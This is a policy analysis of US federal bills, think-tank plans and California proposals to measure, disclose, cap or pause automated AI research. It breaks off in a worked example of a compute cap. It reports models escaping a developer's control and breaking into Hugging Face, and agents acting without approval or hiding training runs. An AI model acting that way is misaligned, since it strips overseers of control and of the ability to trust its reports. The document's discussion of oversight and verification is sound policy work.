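Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed mandatory reporting in June 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to designate the models that could pose significant risks. Their developers would then have seven days to report certain events, including evidence that a model can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Each day of a continuing violation would carry a penalty of up to $2 million, so a report 30 days late could cost a company up to $60 million. The secretary could also issue subpoenas.

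The duty applies only if the model has shown this ability "when unprompted" and the developer knows or reasonably believes that the development could have serious implications for national security or public safety. Nearly all the automation that companies now report begins with a person's request. An agent that turns one broad instruction into weeks of its own research might count as prompted, and its developer would then owe no report. Anthropic's November announcement that it had met its own threshold might not have triggered the duty either, because the announcement was not based on what any one model had done unprompted.

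Moran's bill would give Congress more information than Whitesides's would. Commerce would have to tell congressional leaders and the chairs of six committees about each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if there was an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Moran's office, lists evidence that a model can improve itself among the incidents with a 48-hour deadline. The bill's text does not single out such evidence, so Commerce would have 30 days unless it judged that there was such a risk.

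The reports would be confidential, and no government could use them to regulate the developer or bring a case against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Officials could still use them to prevent a threat to national security or public safety. This protection gives companies a reason to be frank. But Commerce could also learn that a company had automated its research and be unable to use the report to write rules for it, unless the department could show such a threat.

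### Senator Banks's letters

In a June letter, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, urged agencies to consider the possibility of AI that improves itself without human intervention and to account for it in voluntary federal testing, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). The letter creates no legal duty, but the Whitesides bill would put much of Banks's request into law by requiring federal tests to cover AI research.

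Banks identified a gap in that approach two months later. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) contains a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about what the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, calls the undisclosed-models loophole. Banks argued that testing before sale can make most products safe, but that the models in the July incidents were dangerous while still inside the companies. He asked when companies expected AI to speed up AI research substantially, how the government could prepare for internal research agents, and whether to raise the matter with China. The Whitesides bill, introduced three weeks later, still ties its questions to tests before release.

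### OpenAI's blueprint

On June 2, OpenAI published the most detailed plan for measuring self-improvement, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It proposes that CAISI develop the methods, benchmarks and indicators as an urgent priority. Frontier developers would share their measurements with CAISI, and private assessors certified by CAISI would check them periodically. The assessors would also examine powerful models in internal use, including the undisclosed models Banks refers to.

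Developers of the most capable models would have to submit them to CAISI for evaluation before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a release, and if it missed a legal deadline, the company could release the model anyway. Developers would have to publish the findings and their responses. The bill is stronger than the Whitesides bill because companies could not opt out and the public would see some of the results.

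Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the plan clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary that shares OpenAI's title. Khan (2026) objects that there is no agreed way to measure self-improvement, and that CAISI would develop one together with the companies it was measuring. Khan argues that an obligation to monitor something the field cannot define "cannot bind anyone until the measurement exists," and compares the problem to a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after that law, officials had still not settled the definition of a reportable incident.

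OpenAI's own usage shows how hard it is to define recursive self-improvement. In June the company saw "early signs" of it, which it described as AI accelerating AI development. By September its head of global affairs was using a stricter definition. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) reports that agents can do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, but says this is not recursive self-improvement. CAISI would record progress under the first definition but none under the second.

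### Federal law in place of state law

OpenAI's blueprint proposed that Congress pass a comprehensive framework in exchange for preempting, or displacing, state laws that regulate the same frontier safety risks. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", because states test the rules before Congress adopts them nationwide. Khan mainly worries that Congress can preempt state laws in a day, while CAISI would need years to build the measures meant to replace them. California's law is already in force, so companies could have fewer duties in the meantime.

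Two days after the blueprint, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft that also proposed federal rules in exchange for displacing state ones. The draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks. Licensed private organizations would have audited those developers twice a year and reported to CAISI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

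The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. It defines development as what a developer does before deployment, and deployment as making the model available to a third party. Research with an unreleased model would therefore have been left to the federal government, while states could still have regulated products such as companion chatbots. DLA Piper concludes that the draft could have displaced the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft could also have stopped a state from capping automated research.

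The draft federal replacement would have been stronger in places. It would have counted any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas California does so only if someone dies or is injured. But it would have done little about automated research. CAISI would have monitored AI's progress toward "key milestones", with no instruction to measure how much of the research AI was doing. According to a Cato Institute primer, CAISI would also have told Congress about gaps in its own legal authority, so its measurements could have led to new powers.

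Displacing state law proved unpopular. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, as H.R. 9925 on July 23. In December Trahan put forward a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues report that neither this version nor the two other leading bills would displace stronger state laws. OpenAI had also changed its position, saying in September that it would support state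 legislation until Congress acted.

### Whether to measure before restricting

The best argument for starting with measurement is that any limit needs a number someone can check. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could not determine whether the company's progress had doubled. Regular figures from several companies would show which measures are reliable and would be a small burden on the companies. Harrigan, who opposes new mandates, was willing to co-sponsor a bill that only gathers information.

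The reply is that the government might measure the danger accurately but be unable to act in time. Suppose CAISI learned in March 2027 that AI was doing nearly all the research at one company. If Congress took six months to pass a law, and the law took effect 18 months later, the first limits would apply in March 2029. At the doubled pace METR estimated for Anthropic, the company would make four years of progress at the old rate in those two years, and more if the pace kept rising. The 18-month delay is realistic, since Hashim and colleagues report that most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a draft from December, would take effect only after that long. Moran seems to have reached a similar conclusion about relying on reporting alone. A month after the date on the incident bill, Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut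 down or slow dangerous models, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

Congress could give an agency emergency powers now and leave the detailed thresholds until better data is available, as the SAFE AI Act would do for orders to halt. The Whitesides bill could supply some of that data, but the companies whose data an agency would most need could still decline to be tested.

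## Two policy institutes' plans for disclosure

The Whitesides bill would let a company avoid questions about its automated research by declining a federal test. In the same month, August 2026, two Washington policy groups published plans that disagree about whether companies should have that choice. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would require the largest developers to report on their automation every quarter, mostly in confidence. The Institute for Progress, an innovation policy think tank, wants companies to tell the public far more but would not require them to publish figures on automation.

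The institute's report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), came out on August 6 and responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, the July statement by AI company employees. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* on August 10, after security incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Like the institute's report, it is not a bill. ARI's president, Brad Carson, compared AI companies with automakers, banks and drug companies, which already follow federal rules (Rocco, *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*).

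ARI also complained that Trump administration officials were regularly preventing releases of frontier models on criteria they had not specified. Two months later, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration's testing framework was still not public.

### Which companies ARI would cover

ARI's plan applies to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the three state laws. The developer must also have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

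The state laws use revenue instead of spending, so a start-up with $2 billion from investors and no customers could hand all its research to AI without becoming a "large" developer in California. Under ARI's test, the start-up would have to report once it had spent $100 million on training and begun a large enough run.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) concedes that compute is an imperfect measure, because better algorithms let smaller training runs produce equally capable models. The regulator would review the compute figure on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. In May, ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) had already argued for rules that cover developers rather than single models, since a system's abilities come from its models, surrounding software and compute. That reasoning suits automated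 research, where many agents may share the work. ARI also counts internal use as deployment, so its plan would still cover a company that released nothing.

### What a developer would report

Under ARI's plan, every developer's safety framework must cover five dangers: automated AI research; chemical, biological and similar weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI that acts against its developer's wishes. Only automated research has its own reporting program.

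ARI argues first that faster research could bring on all the other dangers sooner, perhaps before the government has updated its rules. It also expects human oversight to shrink as automation grows, so the longer Congress waits, the less time it will have to set up reporting. Finally, the reports would provide evidence that companies now keep to themselves about whether automated research accelerates without limit or stalls.

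ARI bases its schedule on the reports that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). These companies file a 10-Q every quarter and a shorter 8-K soon after an important event. An AI developer would file a report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it has automated its research.

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) had proposed that companies, including large private ones, report AI risks and incidents to investors in the SEC's own forms. ARI would instead send its version to a federal regulator, which could be the Commerce Department or several agencies, and keep most of it confidential. This leaves the word "material" without an obvious meaning, because courts have spent decades deciding what matters to an investor, but nobody has decided which changes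 in a laboratory matter to an AI regulator.

The filings would divide research into four broad categories set by Congress in law. The blueprint's text names one of them, "safety, evaluation, and oversight", and leaves subcategories and measurement rules to the regulator. The main figure in each category would be one that an auditor can check, such as the share of compute used for autonomous work. Companies would supplement it with their own estimates, such as how many hours a researcher would have needed to do the agents' work.

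Compute is a good basis for an audit because companies log it, but it can understate the most important decisions. A model can choose the next experiment in minutes, while running it may occupy thousands of chips for a week. If the regulator counted only those minutes, a laboratory in which AI chose every experiment would seem to have automated almost nothing. To avoid this problem, Fist and colleagues suggest comparing the compute used for experiments that AI designed with the compute used for those that people designed.

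Each filing would also give the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined, and would apply a test of meaningful oversight. The test asks:

- whether people can and do step in before the AI's work feeds into other research
- whether the work arrives slowly enough for a supervisor to assess each action properly
- whether the supervisor has the information and resources to verify that the system is safe
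- whether the review procedures give people real control over what the AI decides

The Whitesides bill has no such test.

### A sample filing

The filing below covers April to June 2027 for an imaginary developer, Example Labs. The last category is ARI's, and the other three are invented to fill out the form.

| Category | Compute on autonomous work, last quarter | This quarter | Autonomous outputs | Outputs a person examined |
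|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing experiments | 4% | 11% | 2,000 | 500 (25%) |
| Writing and running code | 35% | 52% | 140,000 | 2,800 (2%) |
| Training new models | 0% | 6% | 40 | 40 (100%) |
| Safety, evaluation and oversight | 20% | 45% | 14,000 | 140 (1%) |

| Item | Example Labs' answer |
|---|---|
| Can people step in before other research uses the work? | Yes for experiment plans and training runs. No for most code, which needs only an AI check. |
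| Can reviewers keep up? | No. Agents produce about 12,000 outputs a week, and there are six reviewers. |
| Do reviewers have enough information? | Partly. They read the agents' summaries and can open the full logs. |
| Do people have real control? | They approve training runs above $1 million. Agents start smaller runs alone. |
| Material changes | On May 10, agents began starting small training runs without approval. Example Labs filed a notice on May 14. |
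| Responses under the company's framework | Autonomous coding passed the company's 50 percent threshold, so it now keeps all agent logs for three years. |
| Company estimate (supplement) | Agents did work worth 210,000 researcher hours. Staff worked 60,000 hours. |

An official would probably notice the safety row first. AI now does nearly half of the safety work, measured by compute, and people review one result in a hundred. The company is increasingly relying on AI to check AI. To examine every output in the filing, each reviewer would have to get through 2,000 a week, or one every 72 seconds in a 40-hour week.

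The most important change may be in the row with the smallest figures. Agents started no training runs in the previous quarter, and now they start small ones without asking. The official would have known this by May 14, but the state laws would not have required the company to disclose it.

Because the filing sorts work by type, it would not reveal a closed research loop like the one in the earlier example of a laboratory with ten lines. The figures also do not show whether the company's models are improving faster. To find out, the regulator would have to ask for the internal records that ARI would require the company to keep.

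### What happens after a filing

If a filing raised concerns, the regulator could examine the company directly or hire an accredited private verifier to do so under its authority. The findings could lead to stricter reporting for that company, help determine whether it had followed its own framework, and influence the next set of federal standards. ARI's plan would penalize a company for knowingly false statements or missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone, and it would protect a company that corrected its own errors in good faith. Moran's bill would keep most reports from being used in regulation, whereas ARI wants them to influence the rules.

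ARI's plan differs from the state laws mainly in its federal standards. The regulator would set minimum standards for every framework, then review and raise them periodically. Technical requirements could loosen as safety research improved, but no revision could reduce the public's margin of safety. Anthropic dropped its threshold for entry-level research work, but under ARI's plan a company could not drop a threshold that the minimum standards required.

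Government examiners would check both whether each developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. ARI models their ongoing presence on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. If the regulator certified that enough competent private verifiers existed, they could later take over some of the checks on whether developers followed their frameworks, but only government examiners would judge the frameworks themselves. At Example Labs, examiners might conclude that reviewing one safety result in a hundred was too little, and the regulator could then set a minimum review rate for every developer.

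The last resort is an emergency order to halt development, internal use or public release. Only senior officials in offices named by Congress could issue one, after hearing from their technical advisers. The order would take effect at once, before court review, but would lapse after 72 hours unless the government had asked a court to extend it. If the government had asked, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request on a fast schedule, but would lapse if the court did not rule within a fixed period. To uphold the order, the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm, and either side could appeal.

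Example Labs' filing would probably not meet that standard. Thin review of safety work is a reason to worry, but it is not evidence of imminent severe harm. The government would need more, such as signs that agents had hidden training runs from the company.

ARI proposes a second way to stop a company, which the government might use more often. Each developer's framework must say when the developer will stop development or deployment. If there is a dispute about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI thinks the company should halt until the dispute is resolved. The blueprint limits emergency orders to 72 hours but sets no time limit on this kind of halt. Since the government has the final say on whether a developer has met its obligations, an official could cause a long pause just by disputing a safeguard. ARI defends the plan on the grounds that the law would limit officials' discretion throughout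 and that the system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. A bill based on the plan would still need a deadline for settling these disputes.

### What the Institute for Progress wants companies to publish

Fist and colleagues list five kinds of information that companies should disclose:

1. **The science of AI.** This includes how internal models do on long, messy tasks, and how much capability a company gains from more training of each kind.
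2. **AI's ability to do AI research.** Tests would cover engineering, forming and testing hypotheses, and managing a team's work.
3. **Each company's automation.** Examples are how often people review each type of task, how far internal models are ahead of public ones, how the company divides its compute, and what its researchers think.
4. **Risk management and incidents.** Companies would describe their frameworks, what they do to carry them out, and any incidents that come from automating research.
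5. **Model behavior specifications.** These are documents such as Claude's constitution, which set out the values and rules a developer trains its model to follow.

The third kind overlaps most with ARI's filings but is more detailed. Under ARI's plan, the regulator would learn that 52 percent of coding compute went to autonomous work. Fist and colleagues also want to know how that changed the pace of progress, and how much of the change came from other causes such as better data.

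But they would leave the first three kinds up to companies. They want employees to press their leaders to publish, and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum to make publishing normal again. They point out that in 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training method and data in detail, and that in 2022 Google published findings on how compute and data affect a model's abilities.

Fist and colleagues propose legal duties only for the last two kinds of information and for whistleblower protection. Under their plan, Congress would require companies to publish their risk frameworks and behavior specifications and to report incidents to the government. Fist and colleagues think bills already before Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, Moran's bill and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025, would cover all of this except the duty to publish behavior specifications, which would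 need new legislation.

The institute relies on CAISI to obtain some of what companies don't publish. It asks Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, based on its earlier proposal for a staff of 184, and says that managing a response to automated research would probably require much more money. CAISI would have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet, and could place staff inside AI companies, where they would see major research projects and how the companies use their unreleased models. However, the institute does not propose giving CAISI the power to make companies accept these staff, so the companies with the most to hide could keep them out.

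### Why the institute calls its measures "low-regret"

Fist and colleagues look for low-regret measures, which the government would not regret even if the danger turned out to be small. They do this because they think companies' rapid progress toward full automation has empirical support, while the resulting acceleration and its dangers are much harder to predict. In August, Anthropic's tests showed its models improving faster than before, but Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up in the field. Three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

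They propose five criteria for choosing which measures to adopt now. A measure should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. It should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and cost little or bring clear benefits even if research never becomes fully automated. It should not put more cautious companies or countries at a disadvantage. It should not create a regulatory body that someone is likely to misuse, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

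Funding CAISI easily meets these criteria, because the same staff can test whether models can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Fist and colleagues also expect preparation to prevent worse policy. They fear that a government without a plan might respond to a crisis with a blunt measure, such as the proposed ban on new data centers.

Voluntary publication does less well on the fourth criterion. If one company published how it divides its compute and its competitors did not, they would learn from it without revealing anything themselves, and it would attract the most attention from regulators. A legal duty would apply to all of them equally. ARI's plan is therefore arguably better on that criterion, but worse on the fifth, because it would create a powerful regulator that a future administration could misuse. Much of the disagreement between the two groups is about which of these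 risks is greater. Fist and colleagues do not argue at length against requiring companies to disclose automation figures, although the decision not to require this is the part of their plan that most needs a defense.

### Checking what companies say

Six of the institute's 23 recommendations concern technology for verifying how companies use their computing power. Fist and colleagues want it mainly so that companies or countries could trust one another to keep an agreement. It could also help the government check a company's disclosures. They describe four methods:

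- **Meters** on a data center would record limited information, such as how much power it draws. Training a model tends to use more power than running one, and in larger coordinated surges.
- **Chips** could have secure hardware that reports facts about the work they do without revealing the data.
- **Spot checks** would re-run a small sample of computing jobs to see whether they match what the company declared.
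- **AI inspectors** would read a company's confidential records, answer a narrow question such as whether it broke the agreement, and then erase their memory.

A spot check can work with a small sample. Suppose a company mislabels 2 percent of its jobs, and an inspector re-runs 100 chosen at random. If a re-run always exposes a mislabeled job, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. With 200 jobs it is about 98 percent. Fist and colleagues compare this to tax audits, which deter cheating even though authorities don't check every receipt.

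None of these methods is ready for use. By one optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on the problem. The institute proposes that CAISI and industry lead a consortium to fund research, lend out hardware for tests and build a fully verifiable data center. The hardware alone could cost tens of millions of dollars, since a single top-end rack costs more than $3 million. In one competition the institute proposes, teams would receive small computing clusters and make mock agreements with one another. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without being caught, or for proving that another team had broken one.

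Even mature technology would verify only part of a report on automation. A meter might show that a data center was training models rather than serving customers, though a company might be able to disguise one as the other. The meter could not show whether a person or an AI had chosen the experiment. Fist and colleagues similarly say that it may be impossible in principle to verify that a training run aims only to make a model better aligned. To determine who chose an experiment and why, a regulator would still need people who can read the records and interview staff.

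### Confidential or public

| | ARI | Institute for Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Figures on automation | Compulsory, every quarter and after a material change | Voluntary |
| Safety frameworks | Compulsory, and must meet federal standards | Compulsory to publish, but no federal minimum standard |
| Who reads the figures | The regulator; the public gets summaries on safety and a yearly report that combines all companies | The public, except for the most sensitive facts |
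| Who checks them | Government examiners, later perhaps with private verifiers | Outside researchers, and CAISI staff where companies admit them |
| After a worrying report | An examination, stricter duties or standards, and an emergency halt as a last resort | Officials consult guidelines that CAISI has prepared, and consider steering compute and staff toward safety work or products |

Companies tend to report more frankly when their reports are confidential. A company can admit to a regulator that its reviewers can't keep up, but in a report that customers, competitors and anyone who might sue it can also read, it will phrase that fact more carefully or leave it out. Confidentiality also means that the public must trust the regulator to act on the reports, because nobody outside would know if an administration ignored an alarming one.

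Public reports have many more readers, including researchers who can compare companies, find mistakes and build forecasts, as they did when Anthropic published its automation index. A California proposal would go further than either plan by requiring companies to publish reports every month.

As a compromise, ARI proposes publishing summaries only for the safety, evaluation and oversight categories, which it considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. The public would learn that Example Labs' staff examined 1 percent of its automated safety work, but not that its agents had begun launching training runs. The news about training runs arguably matters more, and publishing it would reveal little about how the company trains its models. The regulator could fix this by counting permissions granted to agents as oversight.

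### Objections and answers

The most common objection is that the reports would contain trade secrets. ARI would keep them confidential under the public-records exemption for trade secrets and protect them with security that matches their sensitivity. The exemption would stop a rival company from obtaining a filing through a public-records request, but it would not stop a spy from stealing the filing or a committee of Congress from demanding it. A single regulator would also hold the secrets of every leading American developer. Fist and colleagues expect AI research to become more valuable to foreign intelligence services as automation advances, and they want American agencies to help companies protect it.

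Rivals could also learn a company's secrets through people who had worked for the regulator. ARI would restrict staff from moving between examiners and the companies they examine. But the yearly combined report could reveal more than ARI intends, because the plan covers only a handful of companies. If three developers of equal size filed and the published average for some measure was 40 percent, a developer at 30 percent would know that the other two averaged 45 percent. The regulator might have to publish ranges instead of averages.

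A harder problem is that officials might not understand the data they receive, since even METR found Anthropic's data inconclusive. ARI would have every company use the same measures, prefer figures that an auditor can check, and send in examiners when the figures raise questions. But the regulator must first write the measurement rules, and the Institute for Security and Technology found the same difficulty in OpenAI's plan. Until the rules exist, officials could learn very little from quarterly filings, even those submitted on time. The Institute for Progress relies on many outside experts reading the data, since they may find a pattern that a few officials miss. This works only if companies publish comparable figures, which they seldom do voluntarily.

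Finally, disclosure could speed up the competition it is meant to reveal. If one company learned that another had gained more from reinforcement learning than from larger models, it could also favor reinforcement learning without paying for the experiments. ARI's plan would reduce this danger by keeping such facts from competitors. Fist and colleagues answer that the leading companies in the United States and China probably know most of the industry-wide science already, so publishing it would not change who is ahead. They argue that the public interest in figures about a particular company's automation outweighs the commercial cost. They make an exception for new breakthroughs, especially those foreign companies have not matched.

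Their first answer is weaker than the second. Smaller companies that have not run the experiments would gain from the published results, even if the leaders would not. The institute also wants to lengthen America's lead over China, which it puts at about eight months, and publishing which training methods work best could shorten it. Publishing facts about oversight carries much less of this risk. A competitor that learned how few results Example Labs' staff examine could not use that to train a better model, though it might decide that it could check fewer of its own.

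ARI doubts that companies will volunteer enough information to any audience. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to." In late October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connected ARI's disclosure proposal to the federal AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force was then working out how the government should deal with developers. It could ask companies for similar reports without waiting for Congress, but companies could refuse unless a law required the reports.

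## California's proposals to cap or pause self-improving AI

California could require companies to report on automated research before Congress does, and the state's proposals would also limit that research. On December 7, 2026, the first day of the state's new legislative session, Senator Josh Becker introduced a bill to cap the share of computing power that leading AI companies devote to self-improvement. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced another that would pause such work. Both are Democrats from the San Francisco Bay Area, and as of December 8 both bills were at the start of the legislative process.

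### The September order

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* on September 18. It cites people who apparently tried to use AI to make biological weapons, AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and calls from inside the industry to pace development. The order gave the state's Government Operations Agency until November 16 to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws, and named four that the agency had to consider:

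- placing independent verification organizations inside the laboratories of large developers to carry out periodic audits
- having those organizations check the safety frameworks and reports that companies must file
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, which the verifiers would keep testing
- widening the definition of a reportable incident to cover more kinds of loss of control

The last of these would close a gap in SB 53, California's existing frontier AI law, which counts loss of control as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. The list did not include a cap on self-improvement, though the agency could add one.

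LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of SB 1047, a bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to hire outside auditors. The shutdown requirement, or "kill switch," attracted the most attention, but *California will need more than a 'kill switch'* (2026), a guest commentary in CalMatters, argued that it would not be enough. A kill switch helps only after someone has noticed that a model is dangerous, and it does not affect how quickly new models arrive.

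### Verifiers and auditors

Most of the order's ideas need outside reviewers, and Newsom had signed the two laws to accredit them only in September. SB 813, by McNerney, sets up certification for independent verification organizations, expert bodies that review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state registry and independence standards for AI auditors, who assess whether AI systems comply with state law.

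Senator McNerney's original version of SB 813 would have encouraged developers to meet voluntary safety standards written and published by nonprofit panels. A developer that met the standards and earned a panel's certificate would have been eligible for certain legal protections under state law. Developers with the most to hide could have gone without a certificate, just as they could decline federal testing under the Whitesides bill.

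California's systems for verification organizations and auditors are not running yet. The September order gives the Government Operations Agency until May 1, 2027, to publish its criteria for verification organizations, and until December 1, 2027, to implement the rules for auditors. Any California law that relies on independent checks in 2027 would therefore depend on organizations the state had only begun to approve.

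### The November report

Newsom released the agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington on November 18. Its recommendations appear in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies instead of letting them set their own. Companies would have to undergo independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, report more incidents, and prepare plans for shutting down their models. In an emergency, the state could order them to shut down their models immediately.

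The report also calls for transparency about automated AI research and for the power to cap "the development and use" of recursive self-improvement. The governor's office says the concern is that companies are pushing to use AI to create new AI models in a self-sustaining loop. METR's estimate for Anthropic and the company's declaration that it had met its own threshold both came in the two weeks before the release and may have added to that concern.

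Four experts advised the agency: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the October proposal for comprehension audits; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; and Rob Reich of Stanford University. Hadfield's paper argues that people may approve AI-led research without understanding it. But the governor's announcement describes self-improvement as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input." A company whose staff approved every step without understanding any of them could claim that this description didn't cover its research.

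The recommendation would give the state a power it might never use, rather than impose an immediate limit. Newsom leaves office in January, so whether it becomes law depends partly on his successor. In September, LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reported that both candidates for governor thought AI safety was important but neither would commit to Newsom's plans. Xavier Becerra, the Democrat, won. After the report came out, he pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

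Newsom asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum. Eight days earlier, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, had argued that how California carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

### The state's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company failed to secure and monitor the tests in which experimental models got out of its control in the summer and broke into Hugging Face and other systems. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it lost control of models or they gained access to outside networks. The state also accuses OpenAI of failing to disclose what happened promptly.

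Bonta supports Becker's bill as a way to address the problems behind the lawsuit. The bill's reporting and verification duties are closely related to those problems, but its cap is only loosely related. A company that did no automated research could have run the same test of hacking skill, so a limit on self-improvement would not have prevented the break-in. Outside evaluators working in the laboratory might have noticed the escape sooner, depending on what they were there to check.

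### What Becker's bill would require

Senator Josh Becker's office announced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on December 4 in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* called the bill's limits "speed limits." The bill's sponsors, which in California means its outside backers, are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

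Under Becker's proposal, leading developers would publish a monthly report on their most advanced models, showing how much compute goes to safety work and how much to making models more capable. Independent evaluators would verify the reports. METR set out to verify this breakdown at Anthropic but did not finish. ARI's plan would have companies file quarterly and keep most of the figures confidential.

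Becker's bill would also allow a cap on the share of compute that a company may devote to recursive self-improvement, and a waiting period before the company may use a new model internally to train other models. The California Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's disaster response and already receives companies' risk summaries under SB 53, would review and adjust both limits every quarter.

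Two Focal News reports conflict on when these limits would begin. The first, on December 7, described them simply as duties that companies would face. A day later, *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reported that the emergency office could intervene only after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough that it could threaten security or developers' ability to control their systems. The office could then limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate it, make companies devote a percentage of their compute to reducing risk, and delay the internal use of new models.

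The December 8 account is probably more accurate. Unlike the earlier one, it explains how the limits would come into force, and it fits the November report's recommendation of a power to cap. The office could still adjust the limits quarterly after making a finding and setting them. But a cap that requires a finding might never take effect, whereas a standing cap would bind companies from the day the law did.

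Making a finding should be easier than measuring the speed-up precisely, which METR could not do at Anthropic. According to the December 8 account, the state would need to show only that the pace *could* threaten security or control, and a speed-up anywhere in METR's range might be enough.

It is less clear who would make the finding. Focal News refers to "regulatory findings by lawmakers", which could mean that the Legislature has to decide or that lawmakers would write the criteria into the bill for officials to apply. If the Legislature had to decide, an alarming report in October of an odd-numbered year could go unanswered for three months, because in those years it usually leaves Sacramento in mid-September and returns in January. The findings could also lead to work with companies on alternatives to intervention, which would give companies a chance to negotiate before any limit applies.

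### Which research and which companies

Focal News' December 7 account describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems building more capable successors. This is broader than the governor's description because it doesn't exclude human involvement. The December 8 account describes self-improvement as happening "without human intervention," but also reports that Becker wants to slow the existing practice of using AI to train new models. If the bill's legal definition required the absence of human intervention, the cap would apply to almost nothing that companies now report doing. Without that requirement, it could cover much of what the leading companies do every day.

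Becker said the bill would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them. Existing state laws use fixed compute and revenue thresholds, which any number of companies can cross. A ranking by speed would always cover five companies, even if all of them had slowed down, and would exclude the sixth, no matter how dangerous its research was.

Ranking companies by speed also requires measurements that may not exist. Suppose the fifth-ranked company has sped up by a factor of 1.5 and the sixth by 1.45. METR's estimates for Anthropic alone varied by far more than that gap, so nobody could be confident of the order. If only covered companies had to report, the state would have no monthly figures for the sixth company and might not notice when it overtook the fifth. The rule would work better if the state ranked companies by something it could count, such as total training compute,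 or required reports from more companies than the five it limited.

### A 20 percent cap on 100 units

All figures in this example are invented. A company has 100 units of compute a month, and the state lets it use 20 percent of them for recursive self-improvement. The company uses its compute as follows.

| Use | Units |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 40 |
| The main training run for the next model | 24 |
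| Experiments that staff design and agents code | 10 |
| Experiments that agents design and a person approves | 16 |
| Experiments that agents design and launch alone | 6 |
| Safety research | 4 |
| Total | 100 |

Whether the company complies depends on which rows count.

| What counts as self-improvement | Units | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with no human input | 6 | Yes |
| All experiments that agents design | 22 | No |
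| All experiments in which agents take part | 32 | No |
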